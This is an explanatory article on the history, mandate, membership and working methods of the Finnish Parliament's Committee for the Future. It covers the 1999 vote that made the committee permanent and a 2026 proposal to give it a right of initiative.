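# Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future: mandate and working methods

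## What is the Committee for the Future, and how did it become permanent?

The Committee for the Future (*tulevaisuusvaliokunta*) is a standing committee of the Parliament of Finland, so Parliament must appoint it every electoral term. It has 17 members, all of them members of Parliament, but it handles almost no legislation. It studies long-term questions and the effects of new technology on society, and it prepares Parliament's answer to the Government Report on the Future, a document on long-term prospects that the government gives Parliament at least once a term. Its counterpart in the government is the Prime Minister. The Committee started as a temporary body in 1993 and became permanent in 2000, after Parliament overruled its own Constitutional Law Committee in a vote.

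### A parliament that works through committees

Finland's Parliament, the Eduskunta, has a single chamber of 200 members elected for four years. Committees do most of the detailed work on a bill. The plenary first debates where to send the bill, then picks a committee on a proposal from the Speaker's Council, which leads parliamentary work. That committee hears experts and writes a report, which is its proposal to the plenary. Other committees can send it statements on the parts of the bill that concern their fields. The plenary then debates and votes on the basis of the report.

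Most committees cover the field of one ministry. When the Speaker's Council redrafted Parliament's rules in 1999, it kept this arrangement because the party groups wanted it (Eduskunta, *Puhemiesneuvoston ehdotus uudeksi eduskunnan työjärjestykseksi*, 1999). A few committees have other jobs. The Constitutional Law Committee checks bills against the Constitution. The Grand Committee deals with European Union matters and reconsiders a bill when the plenary changes the text submitted by the committee that prepared it.

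In *The Model for Parliaments in the Future?*, the political scientist Arter (2000) counted fifteen standing committees and described the Committee for the Future as the only one without a policy sector. It also had no bills to deliberate and no part in reviewing the budget. Much of the resistance it met in the 1990s came from these differences.

### From a motion to a temporary committee

Members had been asking for something of the kind since the 1980s. Tiihonen (2011), in *Revamping the work of the Committee for the Future*, recounts that 136 of them put a written question to the government in 1987, with a proposal for a futures unit inside Parliament. Prime Minister Kalevi Sorsa replied that there were no known examples of such research units in parliaments. (Paula Tiihonen was the Committee's secretary from its beginning, so hers is an insider's history.)

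Eero Paloheimo, a Green and former academic, entered Parliament the same year. Paloheimo thought politics was too short-sighted and spent five years canvassing nearly every colleague in person. By 1992 Finland was in its worst recession ever, and the government had just applied to join the European Union. Paloheimo's motion that year collected 167 signatures, a record for an individual member's initiative. The number mattered because amending the constitution within a single term required a five-sixths majority, or 167 votes in the 200-member Parliament.

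The motion would have required every incoming government to give Parliament its plans for the long-term future alongside its ordinary programme, but it did not ask for a committee. The Constitutional Law Committee rejected it in September 1992 for three reasons, which Arter summarises. Parliament might receive several such reports in one term if cabinets fell. A government that had just come out of long coalition talks was unlikely to write a good one. Requiring a government to report on plans beyond its own term of office would also be constitutionally exceptional. The committee did want one report from the government of the day that included experts' views.

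Martti Tiuri, a National Coalition (conservative) member and former professor of radio technology, then proposed a compromise. His text did not change the constitution but required the government to consider binding rules for a report at least once in every electoral term. On 13 October 1992, the plenary voted 96 to 54 for his text over the Constitutional Law Committee's version.

The government delivered its report in autumn 1993, and that October Parliament appointed a temporary committee to consider it. Arter gives the date as 28 October, while Tiihonen gives it as 22 October. Paloheimo chaired the committee. In their reply, finished in December 1994, the members asked Parliament to appoint a committee for the future at the start of each term, as it did its other committees.

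For most of a year after the 1995 election, Parliament did not reappoint the Committee. Tiihonen attributes this partly to opposition among the members, and Arter to reluctance in the civil service. A government report again led to the Committee's revival, this time a report on the future of Europe, along with a dispute over whether the Foreign Affairs Committee, the Grand Committee or a new Committee for the Future should handle it. With the support of the Speaker, Riitta Uosukainen, Parliament reappointed the Committee in February 1996, still as a temporary body, and added technology assessment to its tasks. Paloheimo had left Parliament by then, and Tiuri became chair.

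The committee's temporary status made its daily work awkward. Tiuri told Arter that meetings were hard to arrange and that members came and went during them. The third appointment, in April 1999, went better. Parliament made it straight after the election, for the whole term, with Tiuri again as chair. But the committee's supporters still had to win its reappointment every four years.

### The decision of December 1999

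Constitutional reform gave the Committee a chance to become permanent. A new Constitution, due to take effect on 1 March 2000, would repeal the 1928 act that regulated Parliament's work in detail. Most of those details, including the list of committees, had to move into Parliament's own Rules of Procedure. The Committee asked for a permanent place on that list, and the Speaker's Council put it there. According to Tiihonen, many officials and experts opposed the idea.

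The draft went to the Constitutional Law Committee in October, and its report of 9 December 1999, Eduskunta's *Perustuslakivaliokunnan mietintö 9/1999 vp* (1999), removed the Committee for the Future from the list again. Under section 40 of the new Constitution, a permanent committee's main job is to prepare matters for the plenary, while section 35 lets Parliament appoint a temporary committee for a single preparatory task or to look into a special matter. Section 3 sets out Parliament's basic functions, which are legislation and state finances. The majority thought that a committee whose tasks had no regular connection with those functions should not be permanent. It still wanted the work to continue in Parliament and called for a study of other ways to organise it in time for the next electoral term, but did not propose a specific alternative.

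Arter gives the vote in that committee as 13 to 4. The report contains no tally, but 17 members took part and four signed a dissent in favour of permanence, which is consistent with Arter's figure. The four were Paula Kokkonen (National Coalition), Tarja Filatov (Social Democrats), Tuija Brax (Greens) and Veijo Puhjo (Left Alliance). The split crossed party lines. Ville Itälä, who chaired the committee and led the case against permanence, belonged to the same party as Kokkonen and Tiuri.

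The plenary debated the matter in two sittings on Friday 10 December, and the minutes of both (Eduskunta's *PTK 123/1999 vp* (1999) for the afternoon and Eduskunta's *PTK 124/1999 vp* (1999) for the evening) show a long and sometimes irritable argument about what form the Committee should take. Hardly anyone attacked the Committee's work, which Itälä and most of the other opponents insisted was important.

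One objection was that the Committee did not do the work committees exist to do. Johannes Leppänen of the Centre Party pointed out that it had never prepared bills or the budget and that nobody was proposing that it should. Kokkonen answered that the Foreign Affairs Committee and the Defence Committee also spend much of their time on matters other than current legislation, and that the Grand Committee has no ministry of its own either. The comparison is partly fair, but those committees routinely receive some bills or EU proposals, while the Committee for the Future received nothing comparable apart from an occasional government report.

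The constitutional version of this objection was weaker. Kokkonen told the plenary that Professor Veli-Pekka Viljanen had called permanence a significant change in principle at the hearings but had seen no constitutional obstacle to it. For Viljanen, the questions were whether permanence was expedient and whether the need for the Committee was as lasting as the need for the others. Jaakko Nousiainen, Kokkonen said, had remarked only that the Committee's agenda, methods and relation to the plenary would probably differ from those of other committees. Kokkonen had a stake in the outcome and was speaking partly from memory, but Tiihonen gives the same account. In its own text, the majority claimed that permanence did not match the purpose of the Constitution, but did not call it unconstitutional, which left the plenary free to disagree.

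Other opponents argued that every committee already deals with the future. Pekka Kuosmanen (National Coalition) said that Parliament cannot very well legislate for the past, and that it already had enough committees. Esko-Juhani Tennilä (Left Alliance), a member of the Committee, replied with an example from its current work. He said the information society was changing jobs, and with them education, working hours, pensions and the whole basis of social policy. He argued that no single committee covered all of these subjects, and that the employment committee would hardly have the time.

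Some argued that a temporary committee was enough, and even better than a permanent one. Toimi Kankaanniemi of the Christian League proposed appointing one whenever the government sent a report that needed it. Itälä wanted to keep the Committee's membership and tasks flexible, and said that esteem comes from work, not from a place on a list. Eero Akaan-Penttilä (National Coalition) feared that a permanent committee would fall into routine.

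Tiuri replied to them in the evening sitting that the parties bargain hard over seats on the permanent committees after each election, and that a committee that does not exist at that point has difficulty when Parliament sets it up later. Tiuri said that experience with three temporary committees had shown this. This seems the strongest practical argument anyone made. The gap after the 1995 election was recent, and it had come directly after the Committee asked for a prompt appointment. The quick appointment of 1999 showed that a temporary committee could start on time, but only if Parliament chose to appoint it promptly.

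Supporters also expected permanence to raise the Committee's standing, which they said was poor. Lauri Oinonen, a newly elected Centre member, told the plenary that an experienced colleague had warned against seeking a seat on "a bit of a hoo-ha committee" that might not exist for long. Oinonen voted against permanence. When Arter surveyed the Committee's members a month after the vote, half of those who replied thought that other members of Parliament gave it low status, and the other half said middling.

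Kyösti Karjula of the Centre Party, a member since 1996, made a different argument, which both Arter and Tiihonen single out. The permanent committees mostly work on bills that civil servants have drafted. Karjula argued that if Parliament leaves long-term questions to the same civil servants, it gives up the chance to set the agenda itself. On this view, the reason to have the Committee was that it did not work on bills.

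Jouko Skinnari, a Social Democrat and former minister, supported the Committee but wanted a study of the whole arrangement, including the government's part in it, before Parliament made anything permanent. Only one government official was preparing futures matters, and when Skinnari, as minister, had helped invite the ministries' top civil servants to meet the Committee, only one came. Kokkonen and Markku Markkula (National Coalition) thought Parliament could lead and let the ministries follow.

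The stakes were probably clearest in a short exchange late on the Friday evening. Juha Korkeaoja of the Centre Party had come to support making the Committee permanent because the new Constitution made the Rules of Procedure easy to change, so Parliament could amend them if the Committee turned out badly. Skinnari replied that if amending them was so easy, Parliament could study the question until March and add the Committee then. Itälä doubted that it was easy, given the day they had just spent on it.

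Parliament voted on Monday 13 December. Arter gives this date, and the minutes of the sitting confirm it (Eduskunta's *PTK 126/1999 vp* (1999)). Tiihonen gives 10 December, which was the day of the debate. Kokkonen moved the Speaker's Council's original wording, and Filatov seconded the motion. In what Arter describes as a free vote, 96 members supported the motion and 73 supported the Constitutional Law Committee's text. The 30 absent members outnumbered the margin of 23. Some members applauded, and the deputy speaker in the chair told them that demonstrations had no place in Parliament.

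The draft had to go to the Grand Committee because the plenary had changed a committee's text. The chair suspended the sitting for about half an hour so the Grand Committee could meet, and it agreed with the plenary the same day (Eduskunta's *Suuren valiokunnan mietintö 2/1999 vp* (1999)). The new Rules of Procedure are dated 17 December 1999 and took effect with the Constitution on 1 March 2000.

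### What the permanent status rests on

Three layers of rules hold the Committee in place, and they differ a good deal in how firmly they do so.

| Layer | What it provides | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution, section 35 | Parliament appoints standing committees for each electoral term: four that the section names, and the others on the list in the Rules | Parliament, by constitutional amendment |
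| Rules of Procedure, section 7 | The list of standing committees, with the Committee for the Future on it | Parliament, in the procedure for ordinary bills |
| Rules of Procedure, section 6(10) | The power of the Speaker's Council to issue guidelines on each committee's field | The Speaker's Council, as regards the guidelines themselves |

Section 35 of the Constitution names the Grand Committee, the Constitutional Law Committee, the Foreign Affairs Committee and the Finance Committee, but not the Committee for the Future. The Committee for the Future is permanent because Parliament's Rules of Procedure list it as a standing committee, and section 35 requires Parliament to appoint the committees on that list after every election.

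Since the Committee became permanent in 2000, its supporters have not needed to win a separate decision to bring it back. The parties negotiate its seats along with those of the other committees, and it has its own meeting time in the parliamentary week, which is what Tiuri and the other supporters had mainly asked for.

Becoming permanent did not give the Committee any bills to consider or require other committees to consult it. Its tasks depend on the guidelines of the Speaker's Council and were not written into the Constitution or the list in section 7.

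It also did not make the Committee safe from abolition by Parliament. Any member may propose a change to the Rules, and an ordinary majority can remove a committee from the list, whereas removing the Finance Committee, for example, would require a constitutional amendment. In the Eduskunta report of December 1999, the Constitutional Law Committee stated that proposals to change the Rules should always come to it for preparation. A move to abolish the Committee for the Future would therefore start with the committee that had opposed its permanence. A 2010 survey in Parliament, which Tiihonen cites, found no interest in changing the committee structure during the 2011–2015 term.

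## What can the Committee do if it handles no bills?

Two or three times in a term, the Committee writes the report on which Parliament bases its answer to the government. The rest of the time it comments on other committees' business and studies subjects of its own choice. The Speaker's Council sets each committee's field in guidelines, and Parliament of Finland's *Valiokuntaopas* (2019), the handbook for committee work, lists five items for the Committee:

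- the Government Report on the Future
- statements to other committees, on request, about the future-related side of matters in their fields, and the preparation of any other business that Parliament refers to the Committee
- factors that shape future development, and models of that development
- studies connected with futures research, including questions of method
- assessment of technological development and of technology's effects on society

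The list grew in stages. Koskimaa and Raunio (2020) recount in *Encouraging a longer time horizon* that the first temporary Committee dealt almost entirely with the government's report. Technology assessment was added in 1996, and development factors and models in 1999. The last three items are broad enough to cover almost any subject, and the Committee bases its own projects on them.

This wording allows the Committee to handle bills, since the second item covers any business that Parliament refers to it. But Parliament doesn't refer bills to the Committee, and the Committee has mostly not wanted them.

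### Answering the Government Report on the Future

From parliamentary documents and 14 interviews in spring 2019, half of them with current or former senior officials of Parliament, the political scientists Koskimaa and Raunio pieced together how Parliament answers the report:

1. The Prime Minister and the rest of the cabinet choose a theme, which they usually announce in line with the new government's programme. The Prime Minister's Office directs the drafting.
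2. The government gives the report to Parliament around the middle of the term.
3. The plenary holds a first debate and refers the report to the Committee.
4. The Committee hears dozens of experts, with a heavier share of academics than other committees hear.
5. The Committee writes its own report, about as long as the government's, and proposes resolutions in it.
6. The plenary debates the Committee's report and votes. The resolutions it adopts tell the government what Parliament wants it to focus on.
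7. The government explains in its annual report how it has responded to the resolutions. It keeps doing so until the Committee decides to drop them, even if an election comes in between.

The themes have reflected current concerns: Finland's place in Europe in the 1990s, ageing in 2004, climate and energy in 2009, and the future of work in 2017 and 2018. Tiihonen thought it right for the Prime Minister to choose them, since in the Finnish system the government governs. But in 2011 Tiihonen thought the time for special themes had passed and wanted reports that spanned many sectors. Special themes can also cause friction within Parliament. When the 2009 report dealt with climate policy, the Environment and Commerce Committees found that the Committee for the Future had partly moved into their policy areas.

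The government chooses the theme of its report, but the Committee can widen its answer considerably if the report is narrower than it had expected from its contacts with the Prime Minister's Office. The Committee can also use its answer to try to influence the next theme, because the answer usually comes out at the end of a term, shortly before a new government makes its plans. Koskimaa and Raunio's interviewees said that this sometimes works.

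The government now prepares the report in two parts, which changes what the Prime Minister's choice covers. The Committee for the Future's *Statement of the Committee TuVL 3/2021 vp* (2021) describes the process for the 2019–2023 term. The ministries first drew up a joint picture of the country's prospects without political guidance, with scenarios under the heading "Finland in the Next Generations". From that material, the government then picked the themes it considered most important for a second, more strategic part. This lets Parliament see the civil servants' findings before ministers decide which of them matter.

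The Committee's late answer is a weakness, even though it may be useful to the next government. The last weeks of a term are crowded, so the plenary has little time for a long and complicated report. In 2011, Tiihonen proposed that the government report early in its term and that the Committee answer in time for a thorough debate. In 2020, Koskimaa and Raunio still called timing the main problem of the procedure.

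The resolutions are often vague. A 2007 evaluation by the Prime Minister's Office, which Koskimaa and Raunio cite, found them hard to carry out and monitor because they tended to be abstract and to spread responsibility over several ministries. The vagueness probably comes partly from compromise between parties and partly from the breadth of the themes. A resolution may also ask for very little. In 1994 Parliament adopted one that asked the government to look into appointing a minister of science and technology. Scientists were still asking for a similar minister in March 2011.

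The Committee has written that its resolutions "also bind the following governments". They do so only in the sense that a new government inherits the duty to account for them. It does not have to carry them out, and Koskimaa and Raunio describe the resolutions as general guidelines at best. The duty still seems worth something, since most political promises lapse with the government that made them.

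Since 2017, the Committee has also regularly responded to a second document, the government's report on how Finland is carrying out the 2030 Agenda, the United Nations programme for sustainable development. The government submits this report once a term. Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future*, the Committee's official web page, lists the report among the Committee's duties. Koskimaa and Raunio thought it strengthened the Committee's position considerably. One reason may be that the Prime Minister does not choose the report's theme, because the United Nations has already set the goals.

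All this still gives the Committee very little time in front of the whole Parliament. The plenary takes up the Committee's business six times a term, according to the count that the Committee's secretariat made for the Speaker's Council in *Tulevaisuusvaliokunnan vireillepano-oikeus* (Committee for the Future, 2026). It debates three documents (the Agenda 2030 report and the two parts of the Report on the Future), each once before it goes to the Committee and again when it comes back.

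### Statements to other committees

Statements are a weaker tool, because the committee that receives one can ignore it. Under sections 32 and 38 of the Rules of Procedure, the plenary can order a statement when it refers a matter, or the committee preparing the matter can request one. Committee counsel Manninen explained to the Speaker's Council in *Asian vireilletulosta eduskunnassa, valiokunnan aloiteoikeus* (2026) that any committee may comment on the parts of the state budget in its own field without an order or request, within 30 days of the budget's referral to the Finance Committee.

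The Committee has issued few statements. Koskimaa and Raunio counted 82 from 2000 to 2018, or 4.3 a year, while the average for all committees in 2009–2017 was 19.6 a year. Eighty-one dealt with government reports and budgets, and one dealt with legislation. Interviewees tended to see statements as minor, and even as a waste of time that served only Parliament's formal process.

This attitude softened in the late 2010s. The Committee averaged 3.7 statements a year in 2000–2009 and seven a year in 2016–2018, when it had a new general secretary and was trying to move closer to Parliament's everyday work. Those last three years account for about a quarter of all the statements counted. The faster pace may have lasted, since the numbering of later statements shows at least five in 2020 and three by early May 2021.

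That third statement of 2021, TuVL 3/2021, is an example of how the Committee handles a request. In September 2020 the European Commission published its first annual report on strategic foresight, whose theme was resilience. The report proposed building foresight into EU policymaking, and the Finnish government sent Parliament a paper supporting this approach. Parliament passed the paper to the Committee "for possible measures", which left the Committee free to take no action.

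The Committee heard nine experts and took written statements from four more. Two of the nine, Eero Paloheimo and Jyrki Katainen, were former chairs of the Committee. Katainen, a former Prime Minister, by then headed Sitra, the Finnish innovation fund. The members also questioned GPT-3, a language model, and said in a press release that they might be the first parliamentary committee in the world to consult an AI in a hearing.

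In the statement's most pointed passage, the Committee warned that Finland might end up receiving its scenarios and visions from outside if EU foresight developed without close links to the member states' own systems. The Committee also thought the Commission had skipped a step by starting from themes that politicians had already chosen. In Finland, ministries first survey what may happen, and politicians choose themes afterwards. Some of the experts made the same complaint about the report's green and digital priorities, which looked to them like existing policy rather than the results of foresight.

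The Committee then made many proposals, some more important than others. It wanted EU research money for joint foresight projects, futures education in school curricula across the EU, and a programme to develop foresight methods that use AI. It also asked for a public body to summarise the world's foresight reports every year. This idea came from a study, commissioned by the Committee in 2020, of whether foresight reports had anticipated events such as pandemics and data breaches. The reports had covered such risks fairly well, but the knowledge had not reached the people who could have acted on it. The Committee also proposed that officials assessing the effects of planned legislation should check how well the drafters used the available foresight.

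The statement went to the Grand Committee, which handles EU matters. After more than nine pages of argument, it formally concludes in one sentence that the Committee for the Future agrees with the government's position, "stressing the above points". Members from eight parties took part in the final deliberation, and the text records no dissent. The statement is dated 5 May 2021, almost eight months after the Commission's report, when the Commission was already working on the next one. That is slow for a document meant to influence EU policy, but it covers how the EU should organise foresight in more detail than a busy legislative committee probably would have.

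### Should the Committee comment on bills?

The Committee could use its statements to other committees to comment on legislation as well. Tiihonen noted in 2011 that a committee that wants to comment on a bill can generally arrange it. The Committee therefore stays out of legislation largely by choice, and people have disagreed about that choice since the 1999 debate over making the Committee permanent.

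Koskimaa and Raunio describe the fullest version of this option, in which a committee for the future could routinely write statements on government bills and assess their long-term consequences. This would tie it directly to Parliament's everyday work. Some of the experts who spoke to the Committee in 2021 discussed a similar role, modelled on the Constitutional Law Committee. Parliament would request the Committee for the Future's position whenever a matter would significantly affect Finland's future.

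Tiihonen, who on the whole opposed the change, gave two good arguments for it. First, ambitious members want influence and will stop seeking seats on the Committee if they don't expect to find it there. Second, ordinary preparation does not suit laws with very distant effects, because Parliament needs to consider several possible futures and not only the most likely one. Tiihonen's examples were the new Universities Act, licences for nuclear power stations that would shape energy policy for as long as 50 years, and rules on growing genetically modified plants. A government usually knows about projects of this size when it writes its programme, so Parliament could assign them to the Committee in advance.

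One argument against having the Committee handle bills is its limited time. According to Tiihonen, the Committee met twice a week, usually for one to two hours, and its project groups also held longer meetings. To match the average committee's output of statements, it would have had to produce more than four times its own long-run average. Bills also have deadlines outside the Committee's control, and its members value being able to work slowly.

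The influence might also turn out to be small. Tiihonen pointed out that under a majority government, members can seldom make more than technical corrections to a bill that the governing parties have already agreed on. A committee that commented on everything would become a "submission machine subordinate to others" and lose its prestige.

It is harder to assess whether handling bills would make the Committee more partisan. Koskimaa and Raunio's interviewees said that members discuss matters more freely there than in other committees, partly because its reports deal with broad themes rather than specific, binding laws. The Committee remained non-partisan in the 1990s even on sensitive subjects such as globalisation, so this style doesn't seem to depend on choosing harmless topics. It may depend on not handling bills. Party discipline in Finnish committees is strong, and if the Committee issued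 statements on government bills, opposition members would have good reason to try to include criticism and the governing parties would have good reason to keep it out.

Koskimaa and Raunio write that the Committee, because it stays out of legislation, can be seen as a "harmless sideshow" that survives partly because it threatens no one. Routine statements on bills look like a poor remedy, since they would take up a great deal of the Committee's time and probably weaken its non-partisan style, for influence that the government could easily withhold. Choosing a handful of far-reaching bills each term would solve the problem of time but do little to protect that style, because parties tend to take sides on subjects such as nuclear licences and genetically modified crops. Nobody has tried either version, and the increase in statements after 2015 is little evidence of how they would work, as those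 statements hardly ever concerned bills.

Parliament could also require the government to include an assessment of long-term effects in every bill, which the ministries would prepare. This is close to the Committee's 2021 proposal on foresight in impact assessments. Koskimaa and Raunio doubt that it would change much by itself, because ministers and members might keep reading only the parts about the near future.

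### The missing right of initiative

The Committee can study any subject it chooses. However, besides handling no bills, it cannot ask Parliament to decide anything based on its findings.

Finnish committees have no general right to start a matter themselves, according to Manninen's memo. Under section 39 of the Constitution, a matter reaches Parliament through a government bill, a member's motion or another route provided in the Constitution or the Rules of Procedure. Committees can start a matter only in narrow cases. Any committee can, for example, ask the Constitutional Law Committee to investigate whether a minister has acted unlawfully, or notify the Speaker's Council that one of its own members is neglecting committee work.

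Two other committees have more power to act on their own initiative. The Audit Committee, which dates from 2007 and oversees state finances, may take up a matter in its field and write a report on it for the plenary (section 31a of the Rules). The Intelligence Oversight Committee has had the same right since its creation in 2019 (section 31b). The plenary can then vote on any resolutions the report proposes. Parliament justified these rights on the grounds that an oversight committee that finds a serious problem should not have to wait for the government to raise it. It also expected both committees to bring only significant matters to the plenary and to inform the Speaker's Council in good time.

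The Committee for the Future has had to settle for plenary debates that end without a decision. A committee may request an account from the government or a ministry on a matter in its field. Under section 30a of the Rules, the Speaker's Council may put that account on the plenary's agenda if the committee proposes it, and members then discuss it until the Speaker closes the debate. When Parliament adopted this rule, the Constitutional Law Committee expected such debates to be exceptional.

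Tiihonen called plenary debate on the Committee's own subjects "problematic, but so far the only way", and proposed in 2011 that the Committee get the right to write reports on them, following the Audit Committee's model. The proposal appeared again, in almost the same words, in a 2012 survey by EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies. Tiihonen also considered having the Committee put forward joint motions by its members, but thought this would blur the roles of both the Committee and the members' motion.

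The idea did not move forward until 2 June 2026, when the secretariat of the Committee for the Future asked the Speaker's Council for a new provision, 31c, to follow those for the other two committees. The secretariat argued that foresight depends on initiative just as oversight does, and that Parliament pays for a great deal of foresight but has no procedure for making full use of it. According to the secretariat, the two younger committees got their right when Parliament set them up, but nobody dealt with the question when Parliament made the Committee for the Future permanent in 2000.

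The comparison with oversight holds only in part. An auditor's finding concerns something the government has done, and Parliament has a constitutional duty to supervise state finances. No such duty underlies a study of robots or gene technology, and it is less clear how to decide which studies are significant enough for the plenary. Manninen, whose memo takes no position on the Committee's request, observed that Parliament has rarely granted such rights and has given special reasons each time. Still, the practical case is fairly strong. A right of initiative would let the Committee put resolutions to a vote while a subject is topical, including on subjects the Prime Minister has not chosen, without interfering with other committees' bills. It might also bring in some of the party conflict that the Committee has avoided by staying away from legislation, since members would be voting on what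 the government should do.

According to the minutes, Parliament of Finland's *Pöytäkirja PmNP 67/2026 vp* (2026), the Speaker's Council authorised the Secretary General on 16 June 2026 to have officials draft a change to the Rules that would give the Committee the right to write reports for the plenary on its own initiative. Parliament must still vote on the change. At the same meeting the Council approved a plenary schedule that runs to the eleventh week of 2027, so Parliament has until about the middle of March to vote within the current term.

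## Who sits on the Committee, and how does it gather evidence?

The Committee has 17 members and nine alternates. As in other committees, party groups hold seats according to their strength. Each group asks its members which committees they would like, and Koskimaa and Raunio write that group leaders try to grant those wishes.

Nine parties had seats on the Committee in spring 2026. The National Coalition and the Social Democrats had four each and the Finns Party had three. The Centre Party, the Greens, the Left Alliance, the Swedish People's Party, the Christian Democrats and Liike Nyt had one each. Fifteen of the 17 members appear in the Committee's April report on the first part of the Report on the Future, *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026). The other two appear in the minutes of Committee meetings held soon afterwards, *Pöytäkirja TuVP 20/2026 vp* (2026) and *Pöytäkirja TuVP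 21/2026 vp* (2026).

Anna Kontula of the Left Alliance was chair that spring, and Timo Harakka, a Social Democrat, was vice-chair. The members elect their chair, but the parties seem to do most of the choosing beforehand. The Left Alliance has only one seat on the Committee, yet an earlier chair in the same term, Aino-Kaisa Pekonen, also came from that party, according to a list in the newspaper Kansan Uutiset. In 1996, Martti Tiuri, then the oldest member of Parliament, won the National Coalition's nomination for chair in a party ballot against a former environment minister.

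Membership also changes during a term. Kontula was one of four new members the plenary elected in September 2024 (Parliament of Finland's *Fyllnadsval till framtidsutskottet* (2024)). Mikko Polvinen of the Centre Party followed in February 2026 (Parliament of Finland's *Tulevaisuusvaliokunnan täydennysvaali* (2026)). At least five of the 17 members therefore joined after the Committee had chosen its subjects for the term.

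### A second committee for its members

Arter called the Committee "second string" because its members also sit on at least one other committee. Matti Vanhanen, a Centre Party member, told Arter in 2000 that the Committee's work could not grow much because nobody wanted to give up their other committee seats.

Committee meetings still compete with other demands on members' time, and a permanent place in the timetable has not stopped the coming and going that Tiuri complained of in the 1990s. On Wednesday 25 February 2026, only four members answered the roll call, too few for a quorum, and most of the six who came later stayed for only part of the meeting (Committee for the Future's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 6/2026 vp* (2026)). Two days later, 15 members attended at least part of a remote meeting that lasted just under an hour (Committee for the Future's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 7/2026 vp* (2026)).

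The only figures on how members see their seats come from Arter's postal survey of January 2000. Half of those who replied thought outsiders gave the Committee low status. About two thirds had actively sought their seat. They spent an average of 6.3 hours a week on the Committee's work, and a quarter spent ten hours or more. Members who had served since 1993 spent the least time, three or four hours a week. Two thirds mentioned new knowledge or expertise as a personal benefit.

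These numbers are more than 26 years old and come from only twelve replies, so one reply changes a percentage by about eight points. The response rate of 70.6% was good, but the five members who did not answer may well have been less interested. Arter also had to average the answers of members who gave a range of hours.

Later evidence suggests that demand for seats is still mixed. In its March 2013 entry in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, the Committee acknowledged that it "is not one of the most desired committees after a general election". Koskimaa and Raunio found in 2019 that parties often appoint people who would rather not serve, although a good number of members are always keen. Those who want a seat tend to value the chance to learn about broad subjects.

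### Staff, money and the Prime Minister

The Committee has a staff of four, the same number as in 2000. This is about normal for a Finnish committee, though some with broad fields have six to ten. Olli Hietanen is the committee counsel and acts as secretary. Maria Höyssä, the permanent expert, comes from the Finland Futures Research Centre at the University of Turku. A brochure by the Committee for the Future (2018) already lists both, along with an administrative assistant. Osmo Kuusi was the permanent expert from 1999 to 2011 (Parliament of Finland, 2022). Because members join and leave during the term, these few staff probably hold much of the Committee's knowledge of its own methods.

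The Committee decides how to spend a small research budget, while Parliament's general budget covers administration. The research budget was €73,000 in 2011, and Koskimaa and Raunio put it at around €70,000 a year. The plan in the Parliament of Finland's 2019 committee handbook allots €12,000 for 2019 and €92,000 for each of the next three years, an average of €72,000 a year. The sum had therefore hardly changed in a decade, and inflation will have reduced what it could buy. The amount is lowest in 2019, an election year, presumably because a new Committee is still choosing what to study. The plan also allows €12,000 a year for travel, with separate budgets for the longer trips, and €5,000 for translation and interpreting.

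The Committee's link to the government has become more formal. Arter found in 2000 that the Committee had no corresponding minister and dealt mostly with the officials in the Prime Minister's Office who prepared the reports on the future. It had occasionally asked for a minister for future issues. By 2013 it described the Prime Minister as its corresponding minister, and the Parliament of Finland's web page still does. According to the EPTA entry, only the Prime Minister has responsibilities as broad as the Committee's. However, Prime Ministers have little time, and no bills keep them in regular contact with the Committee.

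### From training to a work plan

Each new Committee starts with training, because most members have never used the methods of futures research. It then usually spends more than six months of its four-year term hearing experts and debating what to study. Members choose which projects to join, and a sub-committee takes charge of each.

In the autumn after the 2011 election, for example, the Committee heard dozens of experts and then chose four subjects: sustainable growth, an inspired society, new ways of acquiring knowledge, and whether the welfare society can endure. It chose them partly out of interest and partly to prepare for the government's next report, which would deal with sustainable growth. It also added three themes that spanned these subjects: unlikely events with large effects ("black swans"), radical technologies, and crowdsourcing (collecting ideas from the public online).

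For each of its first technology studies, the Committee invited the committees that would have to deal with the results to join a steering group of six to eight members, half of them its own. For the study of gene technology in food production, it invited the committees for agriculture and forestry, the environment and the economy. Arter notes that the environment committee's representative was very active. The group compared research laboratories' prices and told the chosen laboratory to write in language that members of Parliament could follow.

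This seems a sensible design for a committee that nobody has to consult. A member who helped set a study's questions has some reason to bring the answers back to a committee that handles bills. The EPTA entry still mentions joint steering groups in 2013, but as something the Committee was trying to create, which suggests that they had not become routine.

Members sometimes do the futures work themselves. During Easter week in 1994, five of them met daily in Parliament and wrote three world scenarios, which differed in how far nations managed to control global problems. Little of this work seems to have reached the Committee's first report. Tuulikki Ukkola, the only Liberal in Parliament, complained in a dissent that the scenarios would have been a better basis for the report, and that a report of this kind should not aim at a bland consensus. Members attached six dissenting statements to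 the report, and a coin toss settled one disputed passage, on family planning as a condition of development aid, in the chair's favour.

### What happens in a hearing

Arter writes that hearings in other committees are generally stiff. The experts speak, members may ask a few questions, and the discussion starts after the experts have left. In the Committee for the Future, members argue with the experts themselves. Kimmo Kiljunen, a Social Democratic member in the 1990s, compared this to an academic seminar, and Koskimaa and Raunio's interviewees described the hearings similarly twenty years later. These accounts all come from people close to the Committee, and nobody has systematically compared its hearings with those of other committees.

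For the April 2026 report, the Committee heard experts in two rounds. In autumn 2025 it asked them to judge the quality of the government's foresight and point out what the government's report had missed. It chose seven themes from their answers, including artificial intelligence, the Arctic and the fairness of the green transition, and heard experts on them the following spring.

The report names 58 people whom the Committee heard in person. Nineteen came from universities, including nine from the University of Helsinki. Eight came from ministries, and many of the others worked at state research institutes. The list includes one industry federation, for food producers, and no trade unions. Most Finnish committees rely much more on interest groups.

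The Committee for the Future's earlier plan for hearings on the EU's approach to AI, *Tulevaisuusvaliokunnan asiantuntijasuunnitelma* (2021), set out sessions on how AI perceives, moves, converses, learns and creates, with a professor from a different university for nearly every session.

Hearing mostly academics and officials suits a committee that wants to understand a subject before positions harden. But interest groups, though partial, know who will bear the burden of a policy and who will resist it. Some of the experts heard in 2025 and 2026 said that the government's report had a similar weakness, because it described the future in terms of states and large structures and gave little sense of who would gain or lose. Academics and officials are not well placed to provide that information.

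### Closed meetings and open events

The Committee for the Future holds open events but normally meets behind closed doors, like the other committees, although accounts often describe it as open. Under section 50 of the Constitution, committee meetings are closed, but a committee may open one to the public while it is gathering information. The Committee's EPTA entry lists closed meetings as an advantage because members can speak more freely.

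The Committee has sometimes used the exception to meet in public. On 11 December 2019, it held a regular meeting as an open hearing in an auditorium in the Little Parliament building, with a roll call, minutes and 13 members present (Committee for the Future's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 25/2019 vp* (2019)).

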